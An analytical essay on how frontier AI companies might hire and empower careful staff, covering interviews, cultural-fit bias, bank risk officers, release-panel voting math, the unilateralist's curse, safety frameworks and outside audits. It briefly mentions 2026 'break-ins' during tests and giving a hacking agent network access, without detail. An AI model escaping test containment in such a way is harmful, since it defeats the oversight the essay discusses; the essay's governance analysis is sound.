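Candidates can invent an attitude more easily than a past action. Sackett and colleagues found that job-specific measures, in which they include interviews with "tell me about a time when" questions, generally predict performance better than measures of general traits. If a candidate describes a project she thought was unsafe, the interviewer can ask whom she told, what she wrote, who disagreed and what happened next. A candidate who was lying would have to invent all these details and keep them consistent.

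Former colleagues can confirm a candidate's story. A manager whose launch she delayed may hold it against her. Recruiters would probably learn more from a colleague who disagreed with her at the time and can say whether she argued fairly and accepted good evidence. They would also have to allow for confidentiality agreements, which could prevent her from describing the incident that shows her at her best.

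A work trial lets the employer watch the behaviour directly. A company could give a candidate a day to finish an experiment and plant a sign that the test environment is connected to the internet when it shouldn't be. Investigating the sign properly would take two hours, leaving too little time to finish the experiment. Candidates who noticed and stopped would have to give up something they wanted, which they don't have to do when answering a hypothetical question. They would still know that the company was watching, and after a few months coaches would warn them to look for the planted sign, so the company would have to keep changing it.

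The most convincing evidence is an objection that seriously harmed the person's own interests. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic before his equity had vested, can hardly have been pretending to care. If, for illustration, 30% of researchers are especially careful, and 10% of the careful ones but only 1% of the others have ever made such an objection, then 30 careful researchers and seven others in every 1,000 would have done so. A recruiter who met one of these 37 could be 81% confident that the person was careful. Among the researchers who had never made such an objection, 28% would be careful, close to the 30% in the whole group.

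A company therefore has good reason to hire someone who gave something up to raise an objection, but no reason to reject someone for not having done so. A company that required it would turn away nine out of ten careful researchers, most of whom may never have faced a situation that called for it. The sacrifice also doesn't show that the objector was right. Some of the people with the clearest records no longer want the job. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters who were demanding a ban on using AI to build more powerful AI autonomously. Jan Leike's move from OpenAI to Anthropic shows that some objectors can still be recruited, at least by a different company.

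Employers can combine several of these measures. Sackett and colleagues found an average validity for job performance of 0.47 across every possible combination of one to five common measures, higher than for any single measure in their table.

AI companies could also test their own interviews by storing culture-interview scores, hiding them from managers, and later comparing them with a frequent outcome, such as how many real faults a reviewer reports. A study would need about 85 employees to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, and about 780 to detect one of 0.1. Anthropic hired far more people than that in a single year. Range restriction would make the interview look less predictive than it is, since everyone in the study would have passed it, but even a rough estimate would be useful.

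### Hiring people like oneself

Interviewers who look for shared values can easily choose people who resemble them. For *Hiring as Cultural Matching*, the sociologist Rivera (2012) interviewed 120 people who hired for elite American investment banks, law firms and consulting firms, 40 from each industry. She also spent nine months inside one firm's recruiting department. More than half of her interviewees ranked "fit" as the most important criterion at the interview stage, ahead of analytical thinking and communication.

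The interviewers mostly used "fit" to mean hobbies, background and manner. A hiring manager at a law firm rejected an invented candidate with suitable grades and relevant experience because his résumé listed lacrosse, squash and rowing, and her firm was "more rough and tumble". A recruiter at an investment bank wanted the same candidate because he played lacrosse. About four-fifths of the interviewees used some version of the "airplane test", asking themselves whether they would enjoy being stuck at an airport with the candidate. One attorney said interviewers use themselves to measure fit "because that's all you have to go on".

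The firms Rivera studied hired mostly new graduates, and many interviewers thought the work required little specialised skill, so they could choose people whose company they enjoyed. AI companies can't ignore technical ability so easily. Anthropic also asks about ethics and safety, which is closer to what fit is supposed to mean. According to Kellogg Insight, Rivera thinks hiring for fit can improve retention and productivity when employers do it well. But she says most do it badly and get "a copy of your existing employees", and that it is often a form of discrimination.

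At an AI company, the shared background might be a way of talking about risk. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. Huxiu says that candidates who worry only about the surface risks of products rarely pass the culture interview. An engineer who spent ten years keeping a chemical plant safe might talk about valves and alarms and seem less serious than a graduate who can discuss human extinction fluently, though the engineer may well be more careful. Candidates with friends inside the company can also learn for free what others pay $4,600 to learn.

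Scoring everyone by the same standard should help, but some measures produce larger gaps between groups than others. Sackett and colleagues report that white candidates outscore Black candidates by an average of 0.79 standard deviations on cognitive tests, 0.67 on work samples, 0.23 in structured interviews and 0.10 on integrity tests. Black candidates score very slightly higher on conscientiousness questionnaires. If scores followed a bell curve and a company set a pass mark that 10% of white candidates reached, about 2.5% of Black candidates would reach it on a typical work sample, compared with 6.5% in a structured interview and 8.4% on an integrity test. This is a drawback of work trials, although a trial that tested whether people report a problem might have a smaller gap than one that tested skill.

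Selecting on risk tolerance would probably affect men and women differently. On average, men describe themselves as somewhat more willing to take risks than women, though the two groups overlap a great deal and the gap depends on the kind of risk. If the gap were, for example, 0.3 standard deviations and equal numbers of men and women applied, a company that used a questionnaire to hire the boldest 10% of applicants would take 12.6% of the men and 7.4% of the women, so 63% of its recruits would be men. If it hired the most cautious 10% instead, 63% would be women.

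Either company would have changed the mix of its staff considerably, perhaps without getting the caution or risk tolerance it wanted. Frey and colleagues found that questionnaire scores are nearly unrelated to how people behave in risky tasks, and part of the gap between men's and women's scores may reflect how they prefer to describe themselves. A woman who had twice stopped an unsafe experiment could lose a place at the cautious company to someone who had only agreed more strongly with the statement "I avoid risks". She would have the better answer if the recruiter asked both candidates what they had done about a hazard at work.

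## Should every role be filled with the same kind of person?

If interviewers can't find enough people who are both bold in research and careful about the public, a company could hire some of each and give them different jobs. Bold researchers would look for new methods, where a failure mostly wastes time and computing power. Careful people would decide when to train a powerful model and when to release it. According to the variance argument, the company would still get breakthroughs, and the careful people could say no on the public's behalf. This works only if they have real authority and know what the bold researchers are doing.

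### Exploring and refining

*Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991) gave management researchers their usual terms for a similar division. Exploration is the search for new possibilities, and exploitation is the use and refinement of what an organisation already knows. March argued that organisations tend to improve at exploitation faster than at exploration, which works in the short run but is "self-destructive" in the long run. The article also influenced work on the "ambidextrous organization", one that tries to do both at once.

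In one of his models, new members of an organisation learn its "code", roughly its accepted beliefs, while the organisation improves the code by learning from members who know better. If everybody adopts the code immediately, nobody is left to correct it. According to *Exploration and Exploitation* (2015), a reader's notes on the article, the organisation ends up knowing more when it has both fast and slow learners, because the slow ones keep their differing beliefs long enough for the organisation to learn from them. The fast learners get most of the resulting gain, even though it comes mainly from the slow ones.

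At an AI company, an engineer from a chemical plant who won't drop her old habits may teach her colleagues something valuable, but her manager could easily notice only that she is slow to fit in.

*Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, a later simulation that extends March's, found that free experimentation helped an organisation learn if it wasn't excessive, and that being too strict in choosing policymakers was better than being too lax. These findings only partly support putting bold researchers under a carefully chosen group of decision-makers. The simulation chose its policymakers for their performance, not their caution, and mistaken beliefs in a simulation don't injure anyone.

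March's terms don't match the two types of recruit very well either. A risk-tolerant manager who hurries a profitable model to market is exploiting what the company knows, while a cautious researcher who looks for unknown dangers is exploring. March gives a company a good reason to employ people who differ, but no particular reason to put the cautious ones in charge of releases.

### Risk officers in banks

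Banks provide better evidence on that point. Traders can earn large bonuses from positions that usually make money but occasionally lose huge sums, so banks employ separate risk managers to restrain them. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) examined whether this works at 72 American bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

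They measured the risk managers' power, not their temperament. Their index covers whether a bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was an executive officer and one of the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covers how often the board's risk committee met and whether any of its independent directors had worked in finance. To measure tail risk, the danger of very large losses, they took the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days each year, which averaged 4.7% across the sample.

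Banks that scored one standard deviation higher on the index before the financial crisis had 10.64% lower tail risk in 2007 and 2008. From 1995 to 2010, the difference was between 5.4% and 13.2%, depending on the statistical method. The higher figure comes from comparing each bank with itself in different years. A bank with stronger controls would therefore have lost about 4.1% to 4.4% on a typical bad day instead of 4.7%, which is a worthwhile reduction but too small to make a dangerous bank safe.

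It is hard to be sure that the controls caused the difference. Executives who have just had a scare may reduce their bank's risks and promote its risk officer at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli think this explains part of the pattern, though their further tests suggest it can't explain all of it.

The banks' history is encouraging and discouraging for AI companies. Banks whose chief executives stood to gain most from volatile share prices tended to have stronger controls, so some firms seem to combine a bold chief executive with strong controls. But the banks that did worst in the Russian crisis of 1998 had weaker controls than others over the next decade, and didn't strengthen them any faster. The companies that most need a powerful risk officer may be the least willing to appoint one. Shareholders may not press them to, since banks with strong controls had higher share returns during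 the crisis but not in ordinary years.

A bank's risk officer can also measure many losses in money and has decades of records, advantages that her counterpart at an AI company would lack. Ellul and Yerramilli measured losses to shareholders, but the worst losses from a dangerous model could fall on people who own no shares in the company.

### Who has to agree?

The effect of careful reviewers depends on how a company combines their judgements. Suppose that five people review every proposed release. Each of them wrongly approves a dangerous model 10% of the time and wrongly blocks a safe one 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If any one of them can release a model, the chance that a dangerous one gets out is

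1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

If each member of a five-person panel independently misjudges 10% of models, safe or unsafe, and all five must approve a release, the panel would approve only 0.001% of unsafe models (0.1⁵). It would also block 41% of safe ones (1 − 0.9⁵).

| Rule | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer can release | 41% | 0.001% |
| A majority must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
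| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |
| Any of these rules, if all five think exactly alike | 10% | 10% |

Blocking two in five safe models would be expensive, and managers would soon look for ways around the panel. A majority vote does well on both counts, but a company that feared a catastrophe might still prefer a unanimous vote for its most dangerous models.

If five reviewers think exactly alike, they catch no more dangerous models than one reviewer would. Even a little shared thinking makes the panel much less effective. If each reviewer approves 10% of dangerous models, and the five act as one person 20% of the time and independently otherwise, they unanimously approve about 2% of dangerous models, which is 2,000 times as many as if they were always independent. Five careful people with the same training and worries could easily be that similar. A company that fills its panel through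 a culture interview should therefore look for people who are careful in different ways, such as a security engineer and a biologist.

The first row of the table is an example of the unilateralist's curse, a term from Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When several people can each take an action alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. In 1859 many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who thought a few would do little harm. The rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

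In the researchers' model, an action has a true value, and each person estimates it with a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, one person acting alone would go ahead about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is about half. Nobody in the model is selfish, reckless or biased towards acting.

People can reduce the problem by requiring a higher estimated value before they act alone. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, if the true values of possible actions also have a standard deviation of 1 around zero, each of four people should act only when her estimate is above 1. In the release example, a 10% error rate corresponds to a dangerous model worth −1.28 and a safe one worth +1.28. If any of four reviewers can release a model and each requires only a positive estimate, 34% of the dangerous models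 are released. If each requires an estimate above 1, only about 4% of the dangerous models are released, along with about 98% of the safe ones.

How cautious a person should be therefore depends on the rule she works under. Someone who can launch a model alone needs to be much more careful than she would on a panel. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the curse works in reverse when everyone has a veto, because the most pessimistic person decides. Filling a unanimous panel with cautious people can then be a mistake. If each of the five blocked 20% of safe models instead of 10%, the panel would block 67% of them.

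Bostrom and colleagues note that some people lack the means to take an action only because they thought it was a bad idea and never acquired them. A vote among those who can take the action leaves these people out. At an AI company, they are the researchers who never applied because they thought the work too dangerous, so even a fair vote among the staff will lean towards going ahead.

One company can't protect the whole industry by having a strict panel. If four of the five main companies have strict panels and the fifth lets one optimist decide, a dangerous model that all five could build still has about a 10% chance of being released.

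### Responsible employees, irresponsible company

A company that appoints careful people can still ignore them. Some critics go further and argue that a company could put the world at risk even if all its employees were responsible people who didn't want it to.

Shareholders lose their whole investment whether the company goes bankrupt or the world ends. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1% chance of destroying the world, while holding it back carries a 5% chance of bankruptcy. A company that cared only about its shareholders' money would release the model because bankruptcy is more likely, but nearly every employee would want to hold it back.

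The company can still proceed by paying people enough to overcome their reluctance, hiring people who see little danger or rarely speak up, or limiting knowledge of the danger to a small team that seldom talks to anyone else. If an engineer refuses to take part, the company replaces her, so her sacrifice achieves little. If everyone refused together, the release would stop, but each of them would have to trust the others to join in. Nobody needs to plan any of this, because companies that happen to be organised this way may make more money and grow faster.

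This shows that such a company is possible, but not that any frontier company is one. Real companies also have a mission, a reputation and staff who are hard to replace. OpenAI's employees solved the coordination problem in 2023 when they threatened to leave together, though their aim was to get their chief executive back rather than to stop a release.

Employees may also stay silent for less sinister reasons. Most people at any large firm treat their work as a job and have no firm opinion about where it leads, so there may be little dissent to suppress. Others may sincerely approve of the risk because they think the world is safer if their company avoids bankruptcy than if a less responsible rival takes its place. That may be true of one company, but employees of every company could believe it, and they can't all work for the most responsible one.

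Unintended selection is the hardest part of the argument to test. Interviewers who never ask about catastrophic risk may still reject worried candidates because they seem negative or a poor "culture fit". People who care a lot about the danger may also feel sidelined and leave without being dismissed. Neither problem would be visible in the company's hiring criteria. But a critic can respond to any test that finds no such selection by proposing a subtler mechanism, and then no evidence could clear the company.

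A company could test its interviewers for bias against caution the way researchers usually test for discrimination, by showing them pairs of invented candidates who differ only in whether they once delayed a launch over a safety concern. If interviewers consistently rated the candidates who had caused a delay as a worse fit, the company would have found the bias without having to know anyone's motives.

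### Careful people as decoration

Companies can also appoint careful people for show. Ellul and Yerramilli's main alternative to their own hypothesis was that banks might appoint risk managers to satisfy supervisors but leave the real power with the traders. In 1994 only 40% of the banks in their sample had a chief risk officer. By 2008 all of them did, but this did not prevent the financial crisis. Over the whole period, the risk officer was among the five best-paid executives only about a fifth of the time.

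The job title alone wasn't enough, but power seems to have made some difference. Ellul and Yerramilli cite research by Keys and colleagues that found fewer defaults at mortgage lenders where the risk manager received a larger share of the top executives' pay. Talented and worried people can lack power at an AI company too. OpenAI's superalignment team, for example, never got all the resources it had been promised.

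High pay may do less to make people independent at an AI company, where much of it comes in shares that could lose value if they object. A company could instead pay its safety chief a large fixed salary and let only the board dismiss her.

To judge whether a reviewer has real power, outsiders would learn more from whether the company changed its plans when she objected than from how often she refused launches. Counting refusals takes a long time to reveal a problem. If one proposed launch in 20 deserves to be stopped, a perfect reviewer would have a 36% chance of approving 20 in a row. A reviewer would have to approve about 60 in a row before an outsider could be fairly confident that something was wrong.

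### When the two groups stop talking

A powerful reviewer is little use if she doesn't know what the researchers know. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, observed that senior managers at some financial firms hadn't realised how exposed their firms were to risky American mortgages, because part of the exposure was in off-balance-sheet vehicles. OpenAI had a similar problem in 2026, when the leaders who handled the July incident didn't know what one of their teams had seen in May.

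Hiring bold people as researchers and cautious people as reviewers could worsen communication between the two groups. The researchers may come to regard the reviewers as an obstacle and tell them no more than the rules require. The reviewers then see only polished requests and become more suspicious, which confirms the researchers' opinion of them. A company could keep the groups talking by moving people between them every year or so. But a reviewer who expects to rejoin the research team soon may not want to anger its leader, and after enough moves the two groups may think too much alike for the reviews to be useful.

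Exploration can also do harm, which the plan overlooks by assuming that the danger begins with training or release. The break-ins of 2026 happened during tests. If a company had let bold people run its experiments and assigned careful people only to release, the careful people would not have been overseeing those tests.

It would be better to divide authority by who could get hurt. A researcher who tries an odd training method on a small, sealed model shouldn't need permission, however unlikely the method is to work. A researcher who wants to give a skilled hacking agent a network connection should, even if the experiment is routine. Researchers would still have to recognise which kind of experiment they were running, since reviewers can't watch every one. A company can therefore hire people with very different appetites for research risk, but it can't safely hire anyone indifferent to risks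 to third parties for a technical role.

### Speaking up and stopping work

Frontier companies have published some of these arrangements in their safety frameworks, which explain how they intend to handle catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 of these frameworks against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for risk governance was 20%. A company could have scored 75% by copying the best provision from each of the 12.

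Anthropic scored 90% for encouraging people to speak up. Its staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees it. The company promised to protect them from retaliation and to send complaints about that officer's conduct to the board. It also promised not to impose non-disparagement agreements that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. xAI scored 75%, partly for protecting employees who tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. OpenAI scored 25% because its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy but didn't promise protection from retaliation. Most of the others scored 10% or less.

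The scores are based on written frameworks, and a company may treat its critics better or worse than its framework says it will. Anthropic's reporting process covers breaches of its own policy, so an employee who notices a danger that no rule covers may have no breach to report, although new dangers are the ones her managers are least likely to know about.

The frameworks gave less protection against managers who listen to concerns and then proceed anyway. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leaders can decide without it. A board committee can review their decisions, and the board can reverse them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision together, and Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officer's job was to make such decisions or to challenge them. Seven of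 the 12 companies scored 10% or less for having anyone who could challenge management.

Commitments to stop were also weak. No company scored above 50% for its policy on halting development when safeguards prove inadequate. xAI's framework said only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system. Anthropic's framework committed the company to pausing the training of more capable models, but Anthropic later removed the promise to pause unilaterally and explained the change publicly at length. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which is about 12 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its 2026 rate. A framework that says only what a developer "may" do is also hard to violate.

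The right to report a danger is different from the right to stop the work. On many oil rigs and building sites, any worker may halt a job that looks unsafe. The nearest equivalent among the AI companies' recent reforms is OpenAI's rule that on-call responders, rather than all employees, should pause an activity after the most serious type of alert. If every employee could halt a training run, the unilateralist's curse would work in reverse, because one person's mistake could stop a run that should continue. With 1,000 employees, each with an independent one in 1,000 chance of wrongly halting a given run, about 63% of runs would be stopped by mistake. The right would be practical only if each halt were short, perhaps a few hours, after which a panel decided whether to continue.

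Employees who go outside the company raise a harder problem. Bostrom and colleagues want people who could act alone to defer more to the group, and they accept that this seems to condemn some whistleblowers. Most of Daniel Ellsberg's colleagues with access to the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War, presumably didn't think he should leak them. The researchers reply that people may remember the leaks that turned out well and forget the others, and that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included outsiders. An AI researcher could likewise consider whose votes should count. Before she publishes the details of a dangerous method, she should give a lot of weight to colleagues who would keep it secret. If she wants to reveal that her company is hiding a hazard from the public, her colleagues are the wrong people to decide, because they own shares in the company while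 the public bears the risk.

Outside auditors could give employees another way to be heard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent experts examine a company's safety decisions as well as its models, reading governance records and interviewing staff. The auditors would periodically reassess matters that change slowly, such as safety culture, and review others after a serious incident. The paper defines four levels of assurance and recommends the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, which isn't yet feasible.

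They also worry about auditors who depend on the companies for their fees, which is the decoration problem outside the company. But even a modest audit could collect evidence that neither a framework nor an interview provides. The auditors could list every serious safety objection employees made in the past two years, check what the company did about each one, and find out whether the people who objected were later promoted, moved or pushed out.
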